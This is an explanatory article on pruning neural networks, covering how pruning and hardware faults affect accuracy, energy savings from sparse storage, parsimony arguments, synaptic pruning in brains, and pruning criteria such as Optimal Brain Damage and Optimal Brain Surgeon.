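# Pruning neural networks to save energy, and whether sparser networks withstand damage better

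## What pruning and damage are, and how damage is counted

Pruning a neural network means removing weights or whole units from it, usually after training, so that it needs less memory and energy but still does its task about as well. The practice dates from the late 1980s and is named for its resemblance to the loss of synapses in the developing brain. The removed parts may also have been useful spare capacity, so anyone who puts a pruned network on a satellite or a cheap low-power chip has reason to ask how well it works after losing more weights, or after radiation corrupts the numbers in its memory. Experiments on this disagree, and the results depend heavily on what the experimenters did to the weights, how they counted the damage, and whether they retrained the network after pruning.

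### Units, weights and accuracy

A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a label. It is made of units, also called neurons. Each unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function. One common function keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. A weight sets how strongly one unit influences another. Weights are also called connections or links.

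Units sit in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. A layer's weights form a table, the weight matrix W, with one row for each unit and one column for each input. In *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference*, Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues (2025) write the layer's main calculation as y = Wx + b, where x is the list of inputs, b the biases and y the sums. Networks for images mostly use convolutional layers instead. In these layers, a small grid of weights called a filter slides across the image and applies the same weights at every position. Each filter produces one channel of output. In pruning, a filter is the counterpart of a unit.

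Training sets the weights. The computer runs the network on examples, measures the error, shifts every weight slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many thousands of times. Test accuracy is the share of correct answers on examples that were not used in training. Most damage experiments compare test accuracy before and after damaging the network. The lowest accuracy to expect is usually above zero, because blind guessing among ten equally common classes is right 10% of the time.

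### Pruning as a mask

A mask M is a table of the same shape as W, with a 1 for each weight kept and a 0 for each weight removed. Pruning replaces W with M ⊙ W, where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, a survey of 81 papers, write the pruned network as f(x; M ⊙ W′). The prime indicates that the surviving weights may differ from the original ones, because most methods train the network further after pruning. Setting a weight to zero gives the same output as deleting it, because a zero weight adds nothing to any sum.

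Sparsity is the fraction of a network's possible weights that are zero. If the mask keeps k weights out of n, the sparsity is 1 − k/n. A dense network has a sparsity near 0. Here is a layer with four inputs and four units, and two ways to remove eight of its sixteen weights:

```
Dense                       Unstructured                Structured

 0.90 -0.10  0.40  0.05      0.90  0     0.40  0         (unit removed)
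-0.20  0.70  0.10 -0.60      0     0.70  0    -0.60     -0.20  0.70  0.10 -0.60
 0.10 -0.30  0.20  0.15      0    -0.30  0     0         (unit removed)
 0.80  0.05 -0.50  0.30      0.80  0    -0.50  0.30      0.80  0.05 -0.50  0.30
```

Unstructured pruning removes individual weights. In the middle matrix, it has removed the eight weights with the smallest absolute values, which leaves a four-by-four matrix with eight zeros. Structured pruning removes whole units, channels or filters. On the right, it has removed the two units whose incoming weights have the smallest total size, which leaves a dense matrix with two rows. The next layer also loses the two columns of weights applied to those units' outputs. Structured pruning is coarser, and here it removed the largest weight in the layer, 0.90, but kept a weight of 0.05.

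Semi-structured pruning is a compromise between the two that removes weights in a fixed, regular pattern. The best-known pattern is 2:4, which keeps exactly two weights in every group of four. The middle matrix above breaks this rule in its last two rows.

The choice of pattern affects damage through how the weights are stored. A small dense matrix can be stored as usual. Zeros within a matrix save memory only if the computer leaves them out, and then, as Tasou and colleagues explain, it has to record where the surviving weights belong. The simplest format stores a row number and a column number with each surviving weight, while the 2:4 pattern needs only two extra bits per surviving weight. These position records are also held in memory, where a fault can corrupt them just as it can corrupt a weight.

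### Kinds of damage

The simplest damage sets individual weights to zero. In hardware, a manufacturing defect or an ageing component can do this permanently, which is called a stuck-at-zero fault. This fault has no effect on a weight that pruning has already removed.

Damage can also disable a whole unit. Mathematically, this is a mask on the layer's outputs instead of its weights, and a 0 in the mask sets the unit's output to 0 for every input. Disabling a unit that receives input from 1,000 units and sends output to another 1,000 also disables its 2,000 weights, so an experimenter could fairly count this as one fault or as 2,000.

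Other kinds of damage alter weights without removing them. In *Robustness in sparse artificial neural networks trained with adaptive topology*, Sulyok, Palla and colleagues (2026) applied two of these to networks with 99% sparsity in all but the last layer. In one test, they added random noise to every weight, with a typical size proportional to the average size of the weights in the layer. This scaling complicates comparisons between dense and pruned networks, because magnitude pruning (removing the smallest weights) raises the average. In the example above, the average size is 0.34 before unstructured pruning and 0.56 among the remaining weights, so the same noise setting would add noise about 65% larger. In the other test, they shuffled weights within a layer, at first swapping only values of similar size and then increasingly different ones. Shuffling keeps the same set of values but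 changes which connection has each one.

A bit flip changes a stored binary digit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The harm depends almost entirely on which digit flips. For example, the number 5 is 00000101 as an 8-bit signed integer, and flipping the last digit changes it to 4, while flipping the first changes it to −123. In 32-bit floating-point numbers, one flip can turn 0.5 into roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flips can also undo pruning by turning a stored zero into a large weight, and they can affect numbers other than weights. *Exploring the Trade-Off Between Structured Pruning and Fault Tolerance* (Vinck, Jonckers and colleagues, 2026) simulates flips in the inputs, weights, biases and outputs of each layer, and in the 32-bit register where the chip keeps its running sum.

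Each kind of damage can be random or targeted. Targeted damage affects the parts that should matter most, such as the largest weights, the busiest units or the leading digits of a stored number. An attacker might target these parts, and an experimenter might do so to find the worst case.

Random damage can be far worse in one run than in another, so a single run is not a reliable measure of its effect. In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) zeroed 40% of the weights in a small unpruned network that reads handwritten digits. Accuracy averaged 70% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 31 percentage points.

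### When pruning and damage are the same operation

Damage that sets weights to zero can be written as a mask, just as pruning can. If D has a 0 for each weight that a fault has zeroed and a 1 elsewhere, a network that is pruned and then damaged has the weights D ⊙ M ⊙ W′. The two masks multiply into one, so the final matrix alone doesn't show which zeros came from pruning and which from faults. Sulyok and colleagues call their damage "pruning". They removed links at random, largest first, or smallest first, always after training and without retraining. Removing the smallest first is ordinary magnitude pruning without the retraining afterwards. Removing the largest first is about as harsh as an attack based only on weight sizes can be.

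Some pruning methods also damage a network on purpose to find out which parts it can do without. *Structured Neuron Pruning in Deep Neural Networks Using Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) describes an algorithm that temporarily silences units to estimate how important they are. The algorithm deletes the chosen units, with all their incoming and outgoing weights, only after the search ends.

Pruning differs from damage in that the weights to remove are chosen and the network can be retrained afterward. When Dangarikar and Merkel removed the smallest 80% of a digit reader's weights and retrained it, it scored 98.33% on clean images, against 98.35% with no pruning. When they instead zeroed a random 80% of the unpruned network's weights and didn't retrain it, it scored 11.80%, close to guessing. Because the two tests differ in both the choice of weights and the retraining, they don't show how much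 of the gap is due to each.

### Three ways to count

To compare a dense network with a pruned one, an experimenter has to decide what "the same damage" means. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights and pruning leaves 200.

One option is to remove the same fraction of surviving weights from each network. A 10% loss then removes 100 weights from the dense network and 20 from the pruned one. Dangarikar and Merkel count this way, zeroing the still-active weights in steps of 10%. This measure is sensible for testing what share of its own connections a network can do without.

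Another way to count damage is to give both networks the same number of faults. Twenty faults hit 2% of the dense network's weights but 10% of the pruned network's, which is a much harder test for the pruned one. Vinck and colleagues, for example, flip a single bit per run, reasoning that two independent particle strikes are very unlikely within the few milliseconds a network takes to process an image.

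The last option is to use a constant fault rate per weight, per bit or per hour of operation, and let it determine the number of faults. If every weight has a 2% chance of failing over the life of the device, the expected number of faults is 20 in the dense network and 4 in the pruned one.

| Held equal | Dense network, 1,000 weights | Pruned network, 200 weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction lost (10%) | 100 faults, 10% of weights | 20 faults, 10% of weights |
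| Number of faults (20) | 20 faults, 2% of weights | 20 faults, 10% of weights |
| Rate per weight (2%) | 20 faults, 2% of weights | 4 faults, 2% of weights |

For weights stuck at zero, a fixed rate per weight gives on average the same fraction lost in both networks, so it asks nearly the same thing as the fraction count. The two come apart when faults are rare. Let each weight have a chance of 1 in 10,000 of failing during a mission. The dense network then has a 9.5% chance of suffering any fault at all, and the pruned network a 2.0% chance. What matters now is a product:

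failures per hour = faults per hour × chance that one fault spoils the output

Pruning reduces the number of faults but may increase the harm each one does. If a pruned network has a fifth as many faults as the original, faults will spoil its output more often only if each one is more than five times as likely to do so.

A network's exposure is the number of bits or operations that faults could strike in a given time. Pruning doesn't always reduce it in proportion to the number of weights. With 8-bit weights, the dense network in the example occupies 8,000 bits, and the 200 weights left after pruning occupy 1,600. But if the pruning was unstructured, each remaining weight also needs a record of its position among the original 1,000, which takes 10 bits. The total is then 3,600 bits, or 45% of the original instead of 20%. If the device stores the pruned weights as zeros, all 8,000 bits stay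 exposed.

Faults can also occur in the arithmetic, and their number depends on how long the chip spends computing. Vinck and colleagues assume a chip that performs a billion multiply-and-add operations per second and suffers one particle upset per hour when fully busy. At ten images per second, a smaller network keeps the chip busy for less time, so fewer upsets occur. They express the result as failures per billion hours of operation.

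Studies have reached opposite conclusions that can both be right, because they count damage differently. According to Vinck and colleagues, Guillemé and colleagues (2025) found that unstructured pruning generally makes networks more sensitive to a single fault per run. Goldstein and colleagues (2020) took into account that a smaller network performs fewer operations and so is exposed to faults for less time, and concluded that pruning can improve reliability.

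### Damaged networks and corrupted inputs

"Robustness" can mean tolerance of damage to the network or tolerance of poor inputs, such as blurred or grainy photographs, which leave every weight intact. A network that is good at one isn't necessarily good at the other. Dangarikar and Merkel tested both using adversarial training, in which the training set includes images that an algorithm has slightly altered to cause mistakes. This made their networks better at reading altered images but worse at tolerating lost weights, with a visible gap once more than 20% of the weights were gone. The size of the effect is uncertain because they tested one small network and the runs varied a lot.

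The best-known study of pruning and robustness, like the two later ones described here, concerns changes in the inputs rather than damage to the weights. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) pruned image classifiers gradually during training, with 30 networks at each level of sparsity. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, 90% sparsity lowered test accuracy only from 76.68% to 72.60%. The losses on corrupted versions of the same photographs were often much larger. Accuracy fell by 8% of its former value on brightened images and by 40% on images with impulse noise (scattered wrong pixels). On unusual photographs that other researchers had picked to defeat such classifiers, it fell from 0.89% to 0.36%. Pruning also changed the networks' most common answer on about a tenth of the ordinary test images, mostly ones that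 were already hard for unpruned networks to classify. Later studies of milder pruning found gains on corrupted images. In *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs*, Da Silva, Pereira and colleagues (2025) pruned three kinds of network to 50% sparsity with further training. They scored errors on corrupted images on a scale where the unpruned originals score 100, and the pruned networks averaged 88.0 on a ten-class task and 98.0 on a hundred-class one. The pruned networks also did better on clean images, so the extra training may account for some of the gain. *Dynamic Sparse Training versus Dense Training* (2024) likewise reports an advantage on corrupted images for networks trained sparse from the start, at sparsities of 10% to 50%. These gains at lower sparsity don't contradict the losses at 90%.

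## Why trained networks are pruned: energy, size and parsimony

Engineers choose a network's layers and units before training, when nobody knows how many the task needs. Training adjusts the weights but not the layout. A network that is too small can't learn the task well, while one that is too large mostly wastes memory and electricity, so it is safer to build one that is too large. Larger networks also tend to be easier to train. Pruning removes some of the excess after training. Its usual purpose is to save energy and memory, but some researchers also expect a simpler network to make better predictions, and many point out that brains grow more connections than they keep.

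### What "over-engineered" means

Han, Tran and colleagues (2015) gave the standard demonstration in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*. They removed every weight below a threshold size, retrained the rest, and repeated the process. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, went from 61 million weights to 6.7 million, while its error rate on ImageNet went from 42.78% to 42.77%. VGG-16, a larger classifier, went from 138 million to 10.3 million, also without losing accuracy. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the first-layer weights that survived mostly came from pixels in the middle of the image, where the digits are, because weights from the blank margins contributed little.

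A network is over-engineered if a much smaller set of its weights can do the task about as accurately. The extra weights may still have helped the network learn. How many can be removed also depends on retraining. AlexNet could lose about half its weights without retraining before its accuracy fell, and about 89% with retraining.

Whether a weight can be spared also depends on the test, because a weight that matters little on average may be needed for rare cases. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2020), in *What a Pruned Deep Neural Network "Forget"?*, trained networks to tell whether people in photographs had blond hair. Only 62 of the 19,962 test images showed blond older men, so a network could fail on all of them and lose almost no overall accuracy. The images on which pruned and unpruned networks tended to disagree came disproportionately from this group.

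Large language models seem to have fewer weights to spare. Mishra (2026), in *F-WANDA*, removed half the weights of Llama-2 (2023) without retraining it. On a multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing scores 25%, the 7-billion-weight version fell from 45.3% to 43.1% with the best pruning method, and to 25.9% when the smallest weights were simply removed. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models*, found that a 7-billion-weight Llama model's predictions worsened quickly beyond 50% sparsity. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 5.47 before pruning, 6.88 at 50% sparsity, 10.4 at 60% and 68.8 at 70%, using the better of two pruning methods. AlexNet's 89% isn't directly comparable, because that network was retrained.

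### The cost of fetching a weight

A large network doesn't fit in the small memory close to a chip's arithmetic circuits, so most of its weights sit in separate memory chips, and moving them takes energy. Han and colleagues give these figures for 32-bit numbers on chips made with a 45-nanometre process. The last column shows the power needed to do each operation 20 billion times a second, the rate required by a network with a billion connections running 20 times a second.

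| Operation | Energy (picojoules) | Power (watts) |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.9 | 0.018 |
| Multiplication | 3.7 | 0.074 |
| Read from on-chip memory | 5 | 0.1 |
| Read from off-chip memory | 640 | 12.8 |

A picojoule is a trillionth of a joule. Reading a weight from off-chip memory takes about 140 times as much energy as multiplying by it and adding the result. For memory alone, the network draws

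20 runs per second × 10⁹ weights × 640 × 10⁻¹² joules = 12.8 watts,

which is far more than a typical phone can sustain. Keeping one weight in nine would reduce this to about 1.4 watts. A network that became small enough to fit in on-chip memory would save much more, because each read there costs 128 times less.

These numbers are old. Manufacturers introduced 45-nanometre chips around 2007, and newer chips use less energy per operation, so the 12.8-watt figure doesn't apply to current phones. But off-chip memory access is still among the most energy-intensive operations, according to the survey *Networking-Aware Energy Efficiency in Agentic AI Inference* (2026).

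The calculation also assumes that the chip fetches each weight for a single input. A server can process several inputs together and use each fetched weight for all of them. With B inputs in a batch, the energy per weight and input is roughly

640 / B + 4.6 picojoules,

where 4.6 is the cost of one multiplication and one addition. This comes to 645 picojoules for a single input and 25 for a batch of 32. Pruning therefore has the most to save on a device that handles one input at a time, such as a phone or a sensor.

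### When zeros save no energy

Setting a weight to zero saves energy only if the hardware then skips some work. Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch (2026) point out in *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints* that ordinary processors carry out every operation regardless of the weight's strength. If half the entries in a matrix become zero and the matrix stays in its usual format, running it uses as much energy as before. A chip could detect zeros and skip the arithmetic, but in the 45-nanometre example this would save less than 1% of the energy for each zero, because the chip would still have to fetch it.

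Software can avoid fetching the zeros by not storing them, but it must then record the positions of the remaining weights. Han and colleagues did this by storing the gap between each remaining weight and the next. In the layers that hold most of AlexNet's weights, each gap took 5 bits, which adds about 16% to the storage for a 32-bit weight.

That overhead was small because the weights were large. Many language models now run with 4-bit weights, and rounding the weights does nothing to shrink the position records. Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *UnionSparse*, measure the problem with a payload-to-metadata ratio, which divides the storage for the surviving weights by the storage for their positions. Suppose that half the weights are zero and that one bit per original position marks whether a weight is there:

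| | 16-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving weights, bits per original position | 8 | 2 |
| Position record, bits per original position | 1 | 1 |
| Payload-to-metadata ratio | 8 | 2 |
| Total storage, compared with dense | 56% | 75% |

Removing half of the weights thus saves 44% of the memory in one case and only 25% in the other. Jiang and colleagues reduce the overhead by letting four weights share one position bit. If any of the four is nonzero, the software stores all four. If half the weights were zero and scattered at random, only one group in sixteen would contain only zeros, so the software first reorders the rows of the matrix to put more of the zeros in the same groups.

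The 2:4 pattern keeps these records short, and recent Nvidia graphics processors have circuits that use it to nearly double the speed of matrix multiplication. But the fixed pattern often forces pruning to remove useful weights. In Mishra's tests, the 7-billion-weight Llama-2 scored at most 32.9% on the knowledge test with 2:4 pruning, compared with 43.1% when the same number of zeros could go anywhere.

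Even with perfect hardware, the number of weights removed is a poor measure of the work saved. Han and colleagues reduced AlexNet's weights by a factor of nine but its arithmetic by a factor of three. The network's first convolutional layer has 35,000 weights but applies them across the whole image, which takes 211 million operations. The network's largest layer has 38 million weights but needs 75 million operations. Pruning the largest layer saves a lot of memory but little arithmetic, so some algorithms use an energy estimate to decide where to prune.

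### Measured savings in language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and reads nearly all its weights for each one, so it should be an ideal candidate for pruning. But Lu and colleagues found that on large graphics processors, at 50% sparsity, every earlier program for sparse matrices ran slower than ordinary dense multiplication. Their own program, tested on Nvidia's H100, fits as many of the surviving weights as it can into the 2:4 pattern, moves most of the rest into empty slots elsewhere, and records the moves. About 18% of the surviving weights need moving.

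The program is faster than dense multiplication while the model is writing, but slower while the model reads its prompt, because the chip then uses each fetched weight for many tokens at once and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Peak memory use for a model with 30 billion weights fell by 21.4%, well short of half, because position records and the model's working data also take up space. On a smaller chip meant for robots and vehicles, Jiang and colleagues report that their matrix multiplication ran 1.56 times as fast as CUTLASS, an Nvidia library, with 4-bit numbers and sparsities from 30% to 70%.

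A faster program usually saves energy, but not always in proportion, because the chip may draw more power while it runs. *Energy-Aware LLMs* (2025) reports that unstructured pruning of 10% to 50% of the weights improved a 32-bit language model's energy efficiency by up to 38%. It also reports a 40.42% improvement for a pruned 16-bit model over the 32-bit version, but this includes the benefit of halving the size of each number.

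Storing each weight with fewer bits can save more than pruning. *Networking-Aware Energy Efficiency in Agentic AI Inference* cites Husom and colleagues' tests of 28 models, in which 3-bit and 4-bit weights cut energy use by up to 79% compared with 16-bit weights. Engineers can combine the two methods, but recording the positions of the remaining weights then offsets more of what pruning saves.

Pruning itself also uses energy. AlexNet took 75 hours to train and another 173 hours to retrain after pruning. A pruned network has to run many times before it saves more energy than the pruning used, which is likely for a product on millions of phones and unlikely for a research prototype.

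### Fewer weights as a simpler explanation

The parsimony argument would hold even if electricity were free. It starts from the idea that, of two explanations that fit the data equally well, the simpler one is more likely to hold for new data. The minimum description length principle makes this precise by measuring simplicity in bits. Imagine sending someone the correct labels for a set of training images that they already have. You could send a network that predicts the labels, followed by a list of corrections, at a total cost of

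bits for the network + bits for the corrections.

The best network is the one with the lowest total. If pruning keeps k of n weights and each takes b bits, the network costs about

k × b + log₂ C(n, k) bits,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k weights to keep. In the earlier example, which keeps 200 of 1,000 8-bit weights, the positions cost 717 bits and the total is 2,317, compared with 8,000 for the dense network. By this standard, pruning is worthwhile if it adds less than 5,683 bits of corrections.

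A shorter description should also reduce overfitting, which happens when a network learns accidental features of its training examples and then does worse on new ones. Han and colleagues found that some pruned versions of AlexNet were slightly more accurate than the original, and attributed this to less overfitting. The evidence is weak, because the improvements were small and could have come from the extra training the pruned networks received. VGG-16's error rate fell by 0.16 percentage points, or 80 images out of 50,000, and the digit reader's by 0.05 points, or five images out of 10,000.

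Counting weights or stored bits overstates how complicated the digit reader's networks are. Listing the labels of the 60,000 training images takes about 0.2 million bits. The dense network, with 267,000 weights of 32 bits each, takes 8.5 million, and the pruned one, with 22,000 weights and their positions, takes about 0.8 million. Both networks need more bits than the list, yet both correctly read more than 98% of digits outside the training set. One common explanation is that training tends to find simple patterns first, even when the network is large enough to memorise every example.

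The success of very large networks also suggests that extra weights don't mainly cause overfitting. If they did, bigger language models would do worse on new questions. In Mishra's tests, the unpruned Llama-2 with 13 billion weights scored 54.8% on the knowledge test, while the one with 7 billion scored 45.3%.

It may still be best to train a large network and then prune it, which is a weaker form of the parsimony argument. Mishra's results allow a rough check, because removing half of the larger model's weights leaves about as many as the smaller model has. The pruned model was better on the knowledge test (52.4% against 45.3%) but worse on the average of seven other tests (62.0% against 64.0%) and at predicting text. With the 2:4 pattern, it was worse on the knowledge test too. So the larger model was only sometimes the better starting point, at least without retraining.

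Networks can also use less energy without losing any weights. A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a review, cites measurements of Mixtral, which uses two experts per token. Mixtral needed about as much energy per token as a dense model with 8 billion weights, but its quality was closer to that of a much larger dense model. This design used two to three times less energy per token than dense models of similar accuracy. The model must still store all its experts, so the design does not make it more parsimonious.

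### What brains spend on connections

An adult human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy at rest. Inoue and colleagues note that a substantial part of this energy goes into maintaining synapses, the connections between neurons. Space also limits the number of connections. If each of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons were connected to every other, there would be about 7 × 10²¹ connections, too many to fit in any skull.

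Even so, young brains build more synapses than they keep. According to Hooker and colleagues, people lose half their synapses between the ages of two and ten. Researchers at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria recently examined whether the brain's memory centre starts with few connections or many. Their results favour a dense start followed by pruning, according to PsyPost's *Neuroscientists discover the brain's memory center starts full and prunes itself down*.

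It seems wasteful to build synapses only to remove them. One explanation was that the brain removes "erroneous" synapses. In *Synaptic Pruning in Development* (1998), Gal Chechik, Isaac Meilijson and Eytan Ruppin proved that this can't be right if synapses follow Hebb's rule, under which connections strengthen between neurons that are active together. They studied a network that stores patterns of activity and recalls a whole pattern from a damaged version of it. The strength of the connection between neurons i and j is proportional to

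Σ (xᵢ − a)(xⱼ − a),

where the sum runs over all stored patterns, xᵢ is the activity of neuron i in a pattern, and a is the average activity. Every synapse, even a weak one, carries some information about the patterns. If the number of neurons is fixed and synapses cost nothing, the best policy is to keep them all.

The answer changes when the number of synapses is limited. A million synapses can fully connect 1,000 neurons, or they can connect a larger group more sparsely. If each neuron connects to a fraction c of the others, N² synapses are enough for N / √c neurons. The number of patterns that the network can store is then

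α(c) × N / √c,

where α(c) is the number of patterns stored per neuron. Lowering c allows more neurons but reduces what each contributes, so there is a best value in between. Mimura, Kimoto and Okada (2003), in *Synapse efficiency diverges due to synaptic pruning following overgrowth*, calculated it as 3.8% when the network deletes its weakest synapses and leaves the others unchanged, in agreement with Chechik, Meilijson and Ruppin's simulations. For a million synapses, this means about 5,100 neurons with roughly 195 connections each. The network has to grow the extra synapses first, because it can't tell which will be weak until it has learned the patterns.

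The number of patterns a pruned network can store depends heavily on which synapses are removed. Mimura and colleagues showed that, when the fraction of synapses kept, c, is very small, a network that keeps its strongest synapses stores 2|ln c| times as many patterns as one that keeps a random selection. At c = 1%, that is about nine times as many.

Real neurons can't compare all the synapses in the brain to find the weakest. In *Neuronal Regulation Implements Efficient Synaptic Pruning*, Chechik, Meilijson and Ruppin proposed a simpler mechanism, in which all synapses gradually decay and each neuron compensates by multiplying the strength of its incoming synapses by a common factor, keeping its total input steady. After many rounds, the weak synapses disappear and the strong ones approach an upper limit. In simulations, this removed 40% to 60% of the synapses while preserving the network's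 memories, whereas recall collapsed after random deletion of only about 20%. The neurons also strengthened the remaining synapses, so it's unclear from this comparison how much of the benefit came from removing the weak ones.

### Where the analogy fails

A synapse uses energy for as long as it exists, so removing it automatically saves energy. A weight in a computer doesn't use energy continuously in this way, and a zero in an ordinary matrix takes as much energy to fetch and multiply as any other number. Pruning an artificial network therefore saves energy only with the right storage format and hardware.

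The two kinds of network also learn differently. Chechik, Meilijson and Ruppin's proof concerns memories stored by Hebb's rule, while most artificial networks learn by repeatedly reducing their errors. A brain removes synapses while it is still learning and has to rely on signals available at each neuron. Engineers usually prune a trained network, often using statistics from the whole network, and can retrain it afterwards. Chechik and colleagues' argument for pruning also depends on using the saved synapses to support more neurons. The closest equivalent in artificial networks is to train a larger network and prune it to the size of a smaller one, which gave mixed results with Llama-2.

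A child's loss of half their synapses also does not show that brains can tolerate injury, because the loss takes years, is selective, and happens while the brain keeps learning. An injury can destroy strong and weak connections alike, so researchers such as Lusch and colleagues simulate it separately.

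## How the connections to remove are chosen

The best connections to remove are those whose removal raises the network's error least. An engineer could measure this for one connection by setting its weight to zero, running the network on the training examples and restoring the weight. A network with 7 billion weights would need 7 billion such tests, and they still wouldn't measure the effect of removing several weights together. Testing every combination is infeasible, because there are about 10²⁹⁹ ways to remove half of just 1,000 weights. Pruning methods therefore give each weight a score and remove the weights with the lowest scores. The score is usually a quick estimate of the weight's saliency, the rise in error that removing it would cause.

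### Random removal and magnitude

Random removal uses no information about the network, so it is the baseline for judging any method that scores connections. Heyman (2023), in *Fine Granularity Is Critical for Intelligent Neural Network Pruning*, compared it with magnitude pruning on ResNet-20, a small image classifier. Removing the smallest 87.5% of the weights in five rounds barely reduced accuracy, while random removal reduced it when only 50% were gone. Heyman trained every network fully after pruning, so training alone didn't make up for choosing weights at random.

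Magnitude pruning scores each weight by its absolute value. It needs no data, and it works well when all the inputs are about equally large. When they aren't, a small weight on a large input can matter more than a large weight on a small one. For example, a unit with weights 2 and 1 has the output 2x₁ + x₂. The table shows this output for four pairs of inputs that are equally common in the training data. The error from removing a weight is half the average squared change in the output.

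| Inputs (x₁, x₂) | (1, 4) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −4) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both weights kept | 6 | 2 | −2 | −6 | 0 |
| Second weight (1) removed | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| First weight (2) removed | 4 | 0 | 0 | −4 | 2 |

Magnitude pruning removes the second weight, even though removing it does twice as much harm as removing the first. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) use the same kind of example in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* to explain why magnitude pruning fails on language models. In models with more than about 6 billion weights, a few of the numbers passed between layers are around 100 times larger than the rest, and the model predicts text much worse without them.

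### Optimal Brain Damage: adding curvature

Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, derived a score from the error itself. If each weight wᵢ changes by a small amount δwᵢ, the error E changes by

δE = Σ gᵢ δwᵢ + ½ Σ hᵢᵢ δwᵢ² + ½ Σ hᵢⱼ δwᵢ δwⱼ + smaller terms,

where the third sum runs over pairs of different weights. Here gᵢ is the slope of the error as wᵢ changes, and hᵢᵢ is the curvature, which measures how quickly that slope changes. The cross terms hᵢⱼ measure how much a change in one weight alters the slope for another. Together the h values form a matrix H, called the Hessian.

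Three simplifications make this usable. Training has brought the error to a minimum, so the slopes are zero and the first sum disappears. Le Cun and colleagues also ignored the cross terms, which amounts to assuming that the cost of removing several weights is the sum of their separate costs. Finally, they dropped the smaller terms, which is accurate if the error rises like a parabola around the minimum. Removing a weight w means changing it by −w, so the cost that remains is

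saliency = h w² / 2.

In the two-weight example, the curvature for each weight is the average square of its input, which is 1 for the first and 8 for the second. The saliencies are 1 × 2² / 2 = 2 and 8 × 1² / 2 = 4, which match the errors in the table. In a network with several layers, the curvature also depends on how strongly the unit's sum affects the final error. Computing the curvature for every weight takes about as much work as computing the slopes, which training does anyway.

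Le Cun and colleagues tested the score on a network with 2,578 adjustable weights that read handwritten digits. Without retraining, removing weights by saliency raised the error much less than removing them by magnitude, and removing them at random raised it too much to plot on the same graph. The predicted rise in error was accurate for about the first 800 weights (30%). After that the real error rose faster than predicted, partly because the ignored cross terms add up as more weights are removed. With retraining, the network could lose about 1,500 weights (60%) and keep nearly the same error.

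### Optimal Brain Surgeon: adjusting the survivors

If two inputs tend to rise and fall together, the weight on one can take over part of the other's job. Optimal Brain Damage can't make use of this, because the cross terms hold that information. Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, kept the cross terms and let all the other weights change when one goes. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, looks for the changes δw that minimise

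½ δwᵀ H δw, subject to δw_q = −w_q,

where the condition means that weight q ends at zero. To solve it, they added the condition to the cost with a multiplier λ and set the derivatives to zero. This gives δw = −λ H⁻¹e_q, where H⁻¹ is the inverse of H and H⁻¹e_q is its column number q. The condition then requires λ = w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq, where [H⁻¹]_qq is the entry of the inverse in row q and column q. The results are

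cost of removing weight q = w_q² / (2 [H⁻¹]_qq)

change in all the weights = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) × H⁻¹e_q.

If the cross terms are all zero, [H⁻¹]_qq equals 1/h_qq and the cost becomes the Optimal Brain Damage saliency again. In the two-weight example they aren't zero. The average product of the two inputs is 2, so

```
H   = | 1  2 |        H⁻¹ = |  2.0   -0.5  |
      | 2  8 |              | -0.5    0.25 |
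```

Removing the first weight now costs 2² / (2 × 2) = 1, and removing the second costs 1² / (2 × 0.25) = 2. When the first weight goes, the second rises from 1 to 1.5. The three rules end up in different places:

| Rule | Weight removed | Remaining weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | the second (1) | 2 | 4 |
| Optimal Brain Damage | the first (2) | 1 | 2 |
| Optimal Brain Surgeon | the first (2) | 1.5 | 1 |

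With only two weights, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon always choose the same one, because adjusting the remaining weight reduces both estimated increases in error by the same factor. With three weights, they can disagree. In one example, all three weights are 1, the first two inputs each have an average square of 2 and their product averages 1.8, and the third input has an average square of 1 and is unrelated to the others. Under Optimal Brain Damage, the estimated increases in error are 1, 1 and 0.5, so it removes the third weight. Optimal Brain Surgeon removes one of the first two and raises the other, whose input is similar, to 1.9, for an estimated increase of 0.19.

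A hardware fault that zeroes a weight doesn't adjust the others. In this example, losing the first weight to a fault would increase the error by 1, more than five times the increase from pruning it with the adjustment. A weight with a low Optimal Brain Surgeon score therefore isn't necessarily safe to lose to a fault.

Hassibi and Stork tested the three rules on a nine-weight network that had learned to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1. Each rule picked a different weight to remove. The network still made no errors after Optimal Brain Surgeon removed its chosen weight and adjusted the others, but even retraining couldn't restore it after either of the other removals. A network with so few weights has little redundancy, so a wrong choice hurts more than it would in a large one. Hassibi and Stork also reduced a network that converts text to speech sounds from 5,546 weights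 to 1,560, retraining it once during pruning, and its test error fell by about 11%.

The method needs a lot of memory and computation. The matrix H has a row and a column for every weight, so for 7 billion weights it would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, and the method updates the inverse of H as it removes weights.

### First-order scores for whole channels

Removing a whole channel is equivalent to multiplying its output by a factor z and changing z from 1 to 0. A first-order score uses only the slope of the error as z changes. Training finds slopes with a backward pass through the network, and a single pass is enough to score every channel.

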